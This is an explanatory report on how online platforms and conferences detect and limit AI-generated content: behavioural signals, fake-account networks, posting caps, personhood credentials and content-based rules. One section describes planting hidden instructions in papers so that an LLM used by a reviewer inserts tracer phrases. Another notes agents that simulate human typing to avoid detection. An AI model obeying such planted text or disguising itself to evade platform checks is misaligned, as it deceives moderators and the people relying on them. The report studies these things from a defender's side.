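Moderators often start with a suspicious post and then look at the rest of the account. user400654, who flagged four people for using ChatGPT, described one of them as an active user who normally posted little more than "Here's some code" but suddenly posted four well-written answers in an hour. Passer By, a commenter in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), also said they relied heavily on a user's history once a post seemed suspicious.

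Comparing users with their own past avoids one of the main problems with detectors. Someone who has always written formal, predictable English won't look suspicious for continuing to do so. But the method requires an account to have a history, and three of the four accounts that user400654 flagged had not been active before.

The table lists the main signals, with an innocent explanation for each.

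| Signal | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rate and timing | Long posts that arrive faster than anyone could write them | The user prepared several posts in advance |
| Pasting instead of typing | Text that somebody produced elsewhere | The user wrote it in another program |
| Near-duplicate posts | One message reused many times | The user answers the same question often |
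| Shared device or network | One operator running several accounts | A family, school or office shares a connection |
| Accounts acting together | Organised posting or voting | Fans react to the same event |

Combining signals helps only if they provide separate evidence. In the draft example, 2.5% of answers are AI-written, and all of those have few drafts, compared with 20% of human answers. Having few drafts therefore multiplies the odds of AI use by five, from 1:39 to 5:39, or a probability of 11%. Suppose posting four long answers in an hour is 40 times as common among AI users as among others. Multiplying the odds by 40 raises them to about 5:1, or a probability of 84%.

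Treating two signals as independent overstates the evidence if both have the same innocent cause. A person who writes four answers offline and posts them together will leave few drafts and post unusually fast. Once a moderator knows that the person writes offline, the second signal adds much less. Before combining signals into a score, a platform needs to measure how often they occur together among honest users.

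A weak signal can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. In the 2023 agreement, Stack Exchange promised to show a notice about the AI ban to anyone who pasted text into the answer box. Moderators had found that many people they warned or suspended hadn't known about the ban. Someone who pastes their own writing from a text editor loses a few seconds reading the notice, and a well-meaning ChatGPT user may decide not to post.

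### Accounts that work together

Behaviour is more revealing when a platform can compare accounts. When one person runs many accounts, a tactic known as a Sybil attack, the accounts may log in from the same device, use the same internet address or register within minutes of one another. None of these links proves much alone, since thousands of mobile phone users can share one address. Coincidence is less likely when a group of accounts share a device, registered on the same day and always promote the same product.

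Timing can connect accounts too. Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random. The chance that a given post from one falls within a minute of any post from the other is about 1.4%, because ten two-minute windows cover 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes. If eight of ten posts match this closely, the match is almost certainly not chance, but it could come from a shared interest. Two football fans may both comment within a minute of every goal, so matches across unrelated topics are better evidence of a connection than matches on one evening.

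Platforms can also look for copied text. A common method splits each post into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs two posts share by the total number of distinct runs across them. "This phone has a great battery and camera" and "This phone has a great screen and camera" share three of nine runs, so changing one word lowers the score from 1 to 0.33. An LLM can reword a message hundreds of times with almost no shared runs. A platform can instead use embeddings to compare the meaning of posts, but honest reviews of the same phone will also be close in meaning. LLMs have made copied text a weaker signal, while links between devices and accounts depend much less on how the text was written.

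Platforms have rules against what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together while misleading people about who is behind them. If a company uses 500 fake accounts to praise its restaurant, it deceives readers about how many customers liked the food, even if a person wrote every review and the food is good. If 500 customers post the same slogan, that may be annoying, but each account belongs to a real customer. An AI-text detector applied to the reviews would miss this difference.

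Stack Exchange has long handled fake votes this way. It publicly bans voting fraud but keeps secret the criteria its programs use to detect it. One user in the 2023 debate described a small market for Stack Overflow accounts with high reputation scores. In the 2010s, the user said, sellers mainly took over abandoned accounts, organised groups to vote for one another or copied other people's answers. The user expected sellers to replace copied answers with AI-written ones because the AI-written ones were much harder to filter. A group that trades votes would still leave the same voting pattern if AI wrote its answers.

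Even the message that restricted moderation of AI-written text left these rules in place. Moderators could still use the rule against astroturfing, or disguised promotion, when someone flooded a site with posts advertising a product.

Conduct rules don't catch everyone who posts AI text. When a real person with one account pastes in a chatbot's answer, there is no network of fake accounts to find. The rules can also wrongly flag genuine groups, because campaigners often share a template and post at an agreed time, which can look like such a network. A platform needs evidence that the accounts are deceptive as well as coordinated.

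### Records of the writing process

Writers can also keep their own records. The version history in a word processor shows how a document changed. Grammarly's Authorship feature labels which parts of a document the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. The organisers of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes relied on drafts and timestamps when they cleared accused authors.

These records are better used to clear a writer than to accuse one. Not everyone keeps drafts, and a platform that treated missing records as suspicious would effectively require everyone to record their writing process.

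Someone who wants to cheat can also create a convincing record. The simplest way is to read a chatbot's answer on one screen and type it on another. The software would correctly report that a person typed every word, but it couldn't show where the words came from. Retyping a long essay takes time, which may deter a student in a hurry, but it would hardly slow down someone posting a short comment.

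Detailed records also reveal more than authorship. A keystroke log can include sentences the writer deleted, the hours they work and pauses that may suggest an illness or disability. Stack Exchange already saved drafts, so its estimate required no new data from users. But few people would expect their saved drafts to be used to check whether they had cheated. A platform can limit the harm by keeping only a count or a total, as long as it doesn't later use that number to accuse individuals.

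### Hidden instructions

A more direct way to catch people who paste material into a chatbot is to plant an instruction in the material. The organiser of an academic conference could add a line to each paper, in white text or tiny print, telling any LLM that writes a review to include a certain phrase. A reviewer who reads the paper in the usual way won't notice the line. But if the reviewer uploads the file to a chatbot and submits its output, the phrase may appear in the review.

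Choosing the phrases at random lets the organiser calculate the risk of a false match. Suppose the organiser has a list of 10,000 unremarkable phrases and secretly picks two for each paper. An honest review might happen to contain two phrases from the list, but the chance that they are the right pair is about one in 50 million. As with a watermark, this figure doesn't depend on how predictable the reviewer's English is. But it assumes that the reviewer never came across the hidden instruction. A blind reviewer's screen reader might read it aloud, and the reviewer could follow it in good faith.

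The test can miss many reviewers who use AI. The model may not follow the instruction, or the reviewer may notice the odd phrase and delete it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary and then writes the review themselves may also pass, even though a ban on all AI use would cover that. Once people know about the method, they can search the file for hidden text before uploading it. A match is strong evidence against a reviewer, but the lack of one is little evidence that the reviewer didn't use AI.

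Social platforms have less use for this method. A question-and-answer site could hide an instruction in each question, but the instruction would interfere with readers who legitimately use an LLM to translate or summarise the page. It also wouldn't affect someone who types the question into a chatbot.

### When honest people look automated

Behavioural signals are least fair to people who use computers in unusual ways. Jamir Nazir, the Commonwealth prize winner, dictates to his phone because of nerve damage in his fingers. Dictated text may look pasted to a system that counts keystrokes, because whole phrases can arrive at once. Word prediction and translation software can have a similar effect. A rule that treats anything other than typing as suspicious would repeatedly flag the same disabled or multilingual users.

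A platform can find out how often this happens only by testing its signals on realistic cases. *Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results* describes how Stack Exchange's volunteers prepared such a test. They collected about a hundred posts they had confirmed as AI-generated, then recorded how quickly each had appeared, how it was written and how it differed from the user's other posts. They designed the experiment to match the conditions in which moderators make decisions.

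Confirmed cases of AI use are probably easier to detect than average, because people who hide their AI use well are rarely caught. A test that includes only confirmed AI users and typical human users could therefore make behavioural signals look more accurate than they are. Tests should also include honest people who paste, dictate or post in bursts, and AI users who are trying to avoid detection.

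AI agents will make such tests less reliable. An agent that controls a web browser can open a page, wait, type an answer with pauses and go back to correct a word, which would leave drafts like a human writer's. In 2023, a user warned Stack Exchange that AI posters might simulate typing to avoid captchas. The user's only evidence was a doubtful browser extension, but software that can do this is now widely available. An operator who wants to post thousands of messages still has to run many accounts or make a few post constantly, and either can attract attention, but an agent that posts twice a day from one established account gives a platform very little evidence.

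## Can reputation, identity checks and posting limits replace detection?

Reputation systems, identity checks and posting limits make it harder to flood a site, because they make accounts harder to get or restrict what each account can do. They can replace detection where the harm comes from volume and new accounts are hard to get. They help much less where accounts are easy to get, and hardly at all where a single AI-written text is the problem.

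### Making spam cost more than it earns

The effort of writing used to limit abuse. Suppose a spammer earns $0.10 from each post that gets through, and a hired writer charges $0.15 a post. Every post loses money. An LLM can write the same post for a fraction of a cent, so the spam becomes profitable. The platform can't make text expensive again, but it can raise the other part of the cost:

cost per post = cost of writing it + (cost of the account / posts the account gets through)

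Suppose a spammer buys an account for $2, earns $0.10 per post, and gets 40 posts through before moderators remove the account. Ignoring the tiny cost of the text, each post costs $0.05, and the spammer makes a profit of $2. If the platform allows the account only 20 posts, each one costs $0.10 and the spammer breaks even.

A posting limit has to cover the account's whole life, because a limit of five posts a day still lets 40 through in eight days unless moderators remove the account sooner. Accounts also have to cost enough to make a Sybil attack, which spreads the posts over many accounts, unprofitable. If each post earns $0.10, an attacker who buys 100 accounts at $2 each and posts 20 times from each only breaks even. If accounts cost $0.20, the same attack makes a profit of $180.

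Real accounts often cost even less. Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column applies the invented income of $0.10 a post.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Posts needed to recover it |
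|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 1 |
| UK | $0.10 | 1 |
| US | $0.26 | 3 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 33 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 50 |

At the American price, a platform would have to stop an account after two posts to make this spam unprofitable, a limit no honest user would accept. The true cost is somewhat higher because some verifications fail. The Cambridge researchers managed to verify fake US Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large provider and over 90% with another. If the first provider charged for failures, each working account would cost nearly five times the listed price.

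Verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because of the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. But strict rules in one country don't protect its residents much, because an operator can register a Facebook account where verification is cheap and use it to post about an election elsewhere. A local number matters more on Telegram and WhatsApp, where accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers think demand from influence operations caused the increase.

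If they are right, some buyers will pay more when they need to. Propaganda doesn't have to make a profit, and a scammer may earn hundreds of dollars from one victim. The cost argument is strongest for spam that earns a little from each of many posts.

Platforms can also charge for accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object in *Personhood credentials* that paid subscriptions are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the most profitable abuse. A refundable deposit of, say, $2 is gentler on honest users, who get it back after a few months, while spammers lose it with their accounts. But users whom moderators ban by mistake lose the deposit too, so the platform still needs to decide accurately whom to ban.

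### Reputation and vouching

Reputation systems require time and effort from newcomers instead of money. Stack Overflow has traditionally required 15 reputation points before a user can vote a post up, and 2,000 before they can edit other people's posts without review. Discourse, a widely used forum program, has five trust levels. New accounts can post only a few links and images, and they gain privileges by reading and taking part. If a spammer spends weeks building up an account, that work is lost when moderators remove it.

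LLMs have made that loss much smaller. An agent can read pages and write harmless comments for weeks at little cost. The waiting period also delays an operator only once. An operator who starts 1,000 accounts every month will get 1,000 mature accounts every month once the first batch is ready.

Buying an account is even quicker. The Cambridge researchers found small vendors who resell existing accounts or build up new ones by hand for sale. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller's price of $0.02 for a Reddit upvote and estimates that 20 votes, costing 40 cents, can lift a planted post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote. This is an opinion article relying on an advertised price, so it is weak evidence that the votes would survive Reddit's checks. But if the price is even roughly right, a high score is a poor guide to how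 many people liked a post.

Vouching relies on established members to vouch for newcomers. arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, asks many first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Vouch, a system for open-source software projects, lets maintainers keep a list of people they trust and refuse contributions from everyone else, so an AI agent can't get on the list just by waiting.

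One careless member can still admit a dishonest one, who can then bring in many fake accounts. If each new member may vouch for ten others, the dishonest member can add 10 accounts, which can add 100 more, which can add another 1,000. A platform can limit how many people each member vouches for, and can hold members responsible for those they admit. Both measures make members more reluctant to help strangers. A self-taught programmer or a researcher outside a university may have good work to offer but nobody to vouch for them.

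ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, gives newcomers extra scrutiny without shutting them out. Under its author policies, moderators check new author profiles that lack an institutional email address. For 2027, ICLR also limits each author to one submission in which none of the authors is qualified to review for the conference.

Figures that ICLR published with the new limit show how well authors' standing predicts the quality of their papers. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. If the committee members' papers had a 30% acceptance rate, about 11 of every 100 papers without a qualified reviewer would have been accepted (75 reached full review, and 15% of those succeeded). Excluding every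 paper without a qualified reviewer would have saved reviewers a lot of work, but ICLR would also have lost those 11 papers. ICLR describes many of the papers in this group as excellent.

### Caps on books, grant applications and papers

In 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, limited each lead investigator to six applications a year. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Few investigators had been averaging more than six a year, so the cap affects few honest applicants, and NIH can enforce it without accusing anyone. The cap is also hard to evade, because a fake scientist with a laboratory and an employer is far harder to create than a fake Reddit account.

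But in the same notice, the NIH refuses applications "substantially developed" by AI and promises to keep using detection technology. If the agency finds AI use after making an award, it may open a misconduct inquiry or end the grant. A cap can't enforce the ban on such applications, because an investigator can have a chatbot write one and stay under the limit. Another approach is to make investigators certify that each application contains their own original ideas, as the medical university UCSF does in its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

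In 2023, amid complaints about AI-written books, Amazon limited users of its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. This stops a program from uploading hundreds of books overnight through one account, but it still allows that account to publish 1,095 books a year.

ICLR's general cap of 20 papers per author is also loose. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers say they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they feared that a lower cap at short notice would hurt junior researchers in large groups.

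The one-paper limit for authors without a qualified reviewer looks stricter. It would have removed less than 8% of all 2026 submissions. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors, or 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted more than one such paper, and those authors could have kept at least some of them. Authors can also get round the limit by adding a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper, and ICLR acknowledges that the rule encourages such "gift authorships". The 20-paper cap at least limits how many papers one such reviewer can cover.

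Submissions to ICLR still rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The caps may have prevented an even larger rise, but they could not stop more people from submitting.

### The STOC experiment

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further than ICLR. Its committee worried that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or their solutions. For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five papers and requires all authors to be human. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors may use LLMs if they disclose any substantial use.

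Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. The video tests whether the author understands the proof, which a detector can't measure, since an author may or may not understand it regardless of whether AI wrote the text.

In November 2026, before the video deadline, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers. The two previous editions had received about 800 each. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing, so the total exceeded that range even with the new rules.

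This is good evidence that a cap of five papers per author can't hold down the total when more people submit. A first-time author with one AI-generated paper is within the limit. The cap may still have had some effect, but nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without it. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, while STOC roughly doubled. But the conferences had different deadlines in a year when AI tools were improving quickly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

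The count also doesn't show the effect of the video requirement, which may have led some authors to withdraw later. Preparing a talk takes hours, even for someone who generated the paper in minutes. An author can have an LLM write the script but would still have to deliver it convincingly to experts.

The requirement creates work for reviewers too. If every author on the list complied, the committee would have 555 to 833 hours of video. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That could harm a good mathematician who has a speech impairment or is uncomfortable in English, much as early detectors harmed people writing in a second language. Authors can ask the chair for an exception.

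STOC and ICLR also differ over anonymity. STOC shows reviewers the authors' names from the start, partly to hold authors accountable for their work. ICLR hides the names during review and publishes them afterwards, even for rejected papers. A careless submission to ICLR can therefore still damage its authors' reputations, but reviewers aren't shown names that could lead them to prefer famous authors over unknown ones.

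### What Reddit and Digg tried

Social platforms can't rely on employers or universities to confirm who their users are, and many users want to stay anonymous. In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced limited checks. Permitted automated accounts would carry an "App" label, and some other accounts would have to verify that a human runs them (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit would check only accounts that seem "fishy" and might restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

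Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Reddit would use government ID only where local law might require it, such as in the UK and Australia. Its first verification methods were Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a sign-in key that a device stores and its owner unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

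A check like this stops a simple script that has no phone to unlock. It doesn't prove that two accounts belong to two people, because one phone can hold passkeys for many accounts. Reddit also has to find the suspicious accounts before checking them, so its identity check can't replace detection. But the check makes detection errors much less harmful, because an honest user whom Reddit wrongly suspects can unlock a phone and carry on without having to prove who wrote anything.

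Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to CyberInsider. If replacements cost $0.10 each, about the average price of an X or Instagram account, the operators could together replace them all for $10,000 a day. Reddit removes many of these accounts before anybody sees their posts, which probably hurts the operators more than the cost of replacing the accounts.

In October 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay's *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (2026) reports that he justified the change as necessary to personalise what people see. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) also gives unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. Requiring a login makes it easier to limit how much each visitor reads, but it adds little proof that the visitor is human, since a program can log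 in with a bought account.

Digg, a once-popular site where users vote on links, planned to rely on trust from the start of its relaunch. According to 9to5Mac, it planned to combine several verification cues and might ask members of some communities to prove that they owned a product. The new Digg opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later. TechSpot reports that spammers arrived soon after the launch, hoping to take advantage of the fact that people still recognized the Digg name.

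Digg blamed its closure partly on bots. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that the company could no longer trust the site's votes and comments, and that its tools had not been enough. He also said that Digg had failed to find a market against established platforms, according to Singh's *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (disassociated, 2026) quotes Digg's closing letter on this point ("Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall"). A more popular site might have survived the same bots.

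Digg's failure is therefore weak evidence against trust systems, especially since it is unclear which of the planned checks were running. It does illustrate two problems for a new site. All its accounts are new, so it has no history to help it tell regulars from bots. And according to Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails*, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. A post there was therefore worth more to a spammer than one on an unknown forum, but an account cost no more. Digg returned in May as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

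### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a stronger check, called a personhood credential, that would still keep users anonymous. It is a digital certificate that its holder is a real person who has not already received a credential from the same issuer. The issuer could be a private organisation or a government, which might offer credentials to everybody with a tax number. The check doesn't have to use biometrics, but it needs an offline step that an AI system can't complete, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document.

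The cryptography then has to let a forum recognise a returning credential without learning whose it is. In one common design:

1. The issuer checks the person and certifies a secret that only the person's device knows.
2. When the person joins a forum, the device combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code, which becomes the person's pseudonym there.
3. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
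4. If the same person tries to join again, the device produces the same code, and the forum refuses a second account.

On another forum the code would be different, so the two sites couldn't link the accounts even if they and the issuer compared records. Phone numbers offer neither protection, because a company can match the same number across sites and a spammer can buy thousands of them.

This makes posting limits work much better, because they apply to people instead of accounts, and it makes bans last. In the earlier example, the spammer bought a new account for $2. With credentials, the spammer would have to pay another person to lend theirs. If people charged $5 and moderators removed each account after 20 posts, the spammer would lose $3 each time and soon run out of willing people.

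Some people would lend or sell their credentials, so Adler and colleagues require credentials to expire or need regular renewal. The limit is one credential per person from each issuer, so a platform that accepts five issuers could have five accounts per person. That is still far fewer than a SIM farm can supply.

The same features can harm honest users. Refugees and homeless people often lack the documents an issuer would ask for. An activist who can't check the mathematics may not believe that a government credential is untraceable. Adler and colleagues discuss both dangers under equitable access and free expression. Allowing several issuers helps, because someone who distrusts the government could use another one. So does making the credential optional, with lower posting limits for people who don't have one.

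Credentials would make wrongful bans harder to fix. Today, a user banned by mistake can usually open a new account. A credential would stop honest users as well as spammers from doing that. A platform that adopted credentials would need shorter bans and a real appeals process, particularly if it based any bans on detector scores.

### Verified people who post AI text

None of these measures shows who wrote a text. A person with a personhood credential, a good reputation and a named profile can paste in a chatbot's answer as easily as anyone else. Schools have an extreme form of identity checks and posting limits, because they know exactly who their students are and usually accept one essay from each, but students can still hand in AI-written essays.

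Defenders of these measures can reply that many platforms don't need to know whether a person or an AI wrote a post. A limit of one account per person would stop a restaurant from posting 500 fake reviews without affecting a real customer who used a chatbot to tidy up a complaint.

Adler and colleagues describe a case that even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss. An operator could run many AI accounts that write nothing and only repost what real people have written, choosing posts that support a political cause. Readers would be badly misled about how many people support the cause, even though people wrote every post.

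## Can a platform penalise bad content without asking who wrote it?

A platform can ban spam, invented references and false claims without mentioning AI. Rules like these are origin-neutral, meaning that they apply based on the quality or harm of the content, whether a person or a model wrote it. They work well when a fault is easy to see and quick to prove. They take more work to enforce when a text looks plausible and only an expert can find the mistakes, and they don't help when readers care who wrote the text.

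### The case for ignoring authorship

A false dosage in a health post does the same harm whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. To remove the post, a moderator only has to show that the dosage is wrong, and the user can reply with a source, whereas neither of them has any way to check a detector score.

Mistakes about authorship also stop mattering. If a moderator removes a post because it contains an invented reference, the removal is right even if the moderator wrongly assumes that an LLM invented it. Users can translate an accurate post with a model without being penalised, but they are still responsible for any falsehood they copy from a chatbot.

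Rules that ignore who or what wrote a post can still be unfair. If moderators mistake clumsy English for worthless content, a rule against "low-quality" posts could hurt people writing in a second language. Platforms can reduce this risk by penalising specific faults rather than a general impression of poor quality.

### Google Search and YouTube

In March 2024, Google replaced its spam rule about automatically generated content with a broader one. The new rule applies whether automation, people or both produced the pages, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Google's current policies define "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". The rule targets unoriginal content of little value "no matter how it's created".

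Google's examples of violations include using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value and stitching together text copied from other sites. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from search results. The rule would also cover a company that paid 200 people to write useless pages by hand, but not a single helpful page written by an LLM.

The rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google has to infer. Google's guidance on generative AI also refers site owners to its instructions for the people who rate search results. Those instructions cover content made with "little to no effort", but effort is hard to judge from a finished page. Effort also doesn't guarantee quality, and an expert using a model can produce a good article in ten minutes. If raters treat a chatbot's tone as a sign of low effort, they are judging who wrote the page.

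YouTube has a similar problem with videos. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content". Channels that break the rule can't earn money through YouTube's partner programme. BuzzInContent's *AI and reused content are still monetisable with originality, disclosure* reports that the rule applied whether or not AI was involved. In July 2026 YouTube reworded the rule and divided it into three categories, which Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) describes as clearer wording for existing rules. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) points out that the changes don't ban AI-generated videos.

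Two of the three categories apply whether a person or AI made the content. YouTube won't pay for generic content that "looks like it's made with a template", or for "off-putting" content that relies on shock or emotional manipulation. It includes AI-generated videos among its examples of generic content, but only if they seem mass-produced and the creator adds no original insight.

The third category covers AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics such as health, law or money. An AI "doctor" can't earn money from health advice, and YouTube lists no exception for correct advice. The category would not cover a real person reading the same script.

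Withholding advertising income is a suitable penalty for repetitive videos, because most people who make them want that income. It would not deter a propagandist who never expected to earn anything.

### How Wikipedia moved from faults to authorship

English Wikipedia began with a rule based on visible faults and adopted one based on authorship within a year. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but in August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated pages at once. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, a page qualified if it contained a chatbot's words to its user, such as "Here is your article about", or if its sources were invented or irrelevant. One argument for the change, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, was that editors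 needed to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it.

*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* records that Wikipedia's criterion was originally titled "LLM-generated pages without human review". Invented sources suggested both that a model had written the page and that nobody had checked it. The criterion was not origin-neutral, since it used faults as evidence of AI use. But a mistake about authorship did little harm, because a page with invented sources did not belong on Wikipedia anyway.

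Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the cleanup project, called speedy deletion a "band-aid". Suspected AI articles without the listed faults still stayed up while editors discussed them. By early 2026, editors "were being overwhelmed" by problems involving LLMs, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March, they accepted a much broader rule.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still use an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the suggestions, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance. The stated reason for the ban is that LLM text often has certain faults, but the ban also covers an accurate, well-sourced article if an LLM wrote it.

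The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in August that editors had also changed the speedy-deletion criterion to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and list more technical signs of AI use. Wikipedia's experience suggests that a fault-based rule can be too slow for volunteers when many pages look plausible and each takes a long time to check.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing rules out a high detector score as grounds for speedy deletion. The guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone penalises an editor, because some people write like LLMs. The advice page also warns editors not to simply tidy up the signs of AI writing, because removing stray chatbot formatting can leave a worse problem, such as a claim that its source doesn't support, and make it harder to find.

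### arXiv and invented references

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The section said LLMs had made such papers quick to produce, but the rule applies regardless of how a paper was written, even to a survey that someone spent a year writing by hand. It saves arXiv's moderators time by leaving the checking to journals and conferences, but honest authors have to wait longer to post their papers.

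In May 2026, arXiv announced penalties for papers containing unchecked LLM output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as quoted by FlowingData (2026). The penalty still depends on how the text was generated, because it requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Offenders are banned for a year, after which arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

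Dietterich's examples include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the author to fill in real numbers from the experiments (404 Media). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026).

An invented reference is much easier to prove than AI authorship, because arXiv can check whether the cited paper exists. But people do get titles and years wrong, so arXiv should let authors identify the paper they meant before banning them.

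Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Invented references are also becoming a less useful sign. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that research tools almost never invent references if they retrieve real papers and verify citations with ordinary code. He bases this on earlier studies and his own test of 100 references. These tools still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support, and a moderator has to read the paper to find that error, whereas looking up a title takes seconds.

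The table compares the rules. Several mention AI without making it grounds for a penalty, and others use visible faults to prove AI use.

| Rule | Grounds for a penalty | Role of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse in search | Many pages of little value, made to manipulate rankings | None |
| Generic or repetitive videos | Videos that viewers would find interchangeable | None |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "expert" gives advice | Required |
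| Wikipedia speedy deletion, 2025 | Chatbot phrases, or invented or irrelevant sources | Faults are evidence of it |
| Wikipedia speedy deletion, 2026 | Unambiguous signs that an LLM wrote the page | Required |
| Wikipedia article guideline | An LLM wrote or rewrote article text | Required |
| arXiv rule on review papers | No journal or conference has accepted the paper | None |
| arXiv one-year ban | Clear proof that authors left LLM output unchecked | Faults are evidence of it |

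### Open-source software and the curl bug bounty

Rules that ignore who or what wrote something suit computer code because reviewers can run and test it. In *AI disclosure*, an IETF mailing list discussion among people who write internet standards, a developer says that FRR, an open-source networking project, decided it "really doesn't matter" whether AI helped write a change. The developer explains that FRR's maintainers review every change before accepting it.

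A reply agreed about code but not about documents that could become contractual requirements or evidence in an intellectual property dispute. Who wrote a document can matter legally, whether the document is good or bad.

The Linux kernel project also accepts AI-assisted code. A human contributor must review the code, certify that they have the right to submit it and take full responsibility for it. The project asks contributors to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

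These policies assume that somebody has time to review every contribution. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows what can happen when reviewers can't keep up. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two reports a week. About 5% of the reports so far that year had described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four members of a seven-person team examined each report, and each of them usually spent at least half an hour on it.

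If three people each spend half an hour on every report, each real vulnerability takes ten hours of work to find when 15% of reports are real, and 30 hours when 5% are. Stenberg considered about 20% of the reports to be worthless AI output. Most of the bad reports weren't recognisably AI-written, so even a detector that removed all of the worthless AI output would have raised the share of real vulnerabilities only from 5% to about 6%.

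curl ended the bounty in January 2026. This was an origin-neutral response, because it removed the reward for guessing whether a person or a model made the guess. It also ended payments to honest researchers, who had received more than $100,000 over the life of the programme.

By April, Stenberg said that worthless AI reports had given way to a flood of ordinary ones, many of them very good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. AI tools had meanwhile become better at finding flaws, so ending the bounty may not explain the improvement. Penalties for bad reports can't reduce this workload, because good reports take time to check too.

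### The cost of checking

An LLM can write a post in seconds, but a reviewer might need five minutes to judge it. At that rate, a platform with 100,000 posts a day would need about 8,300 hours of reviewing a day, or more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, to judge every post. Stack Overflow's volunteers faced this problem in 2022.

Reviewers can save time by stopping at the first disqualifying fault. If a paper has 40 references and each takes 30 seconds to look up, checking them all takes 20 minutes. If four are invented, a reviewer who checks in random order will find the first after about eight references on average, or four minutes. But a paper with no invented references still takes the full 20 minutes, so stopping early saves little time when most submissions are good.

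The reviewer could instead check only ten random references. That takes at most five minutes, but the paper with four invented references has a 30% chance of passing. If only one of the 40 were invented, the chance would be 75%.

Sampling works better on accounts that post in bulk. Checking a random 5% of posts on the same platform would take about 52 full-time reviewers. If they always recognise spam, an account that posts it 40 times has an 87% chance of being caught, while one that posts it twice has about a 10% chance.

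If moderators remove the account the first time they catch an offence, an average of 19 posts get through before that. At $0.10 a post, those earn $1.90, so a spammer who paid $2 for the account loses $0.10 on average. If accounts cost only $0.10, moderators would have to check more than half of all posts to make the spam unprofitable.

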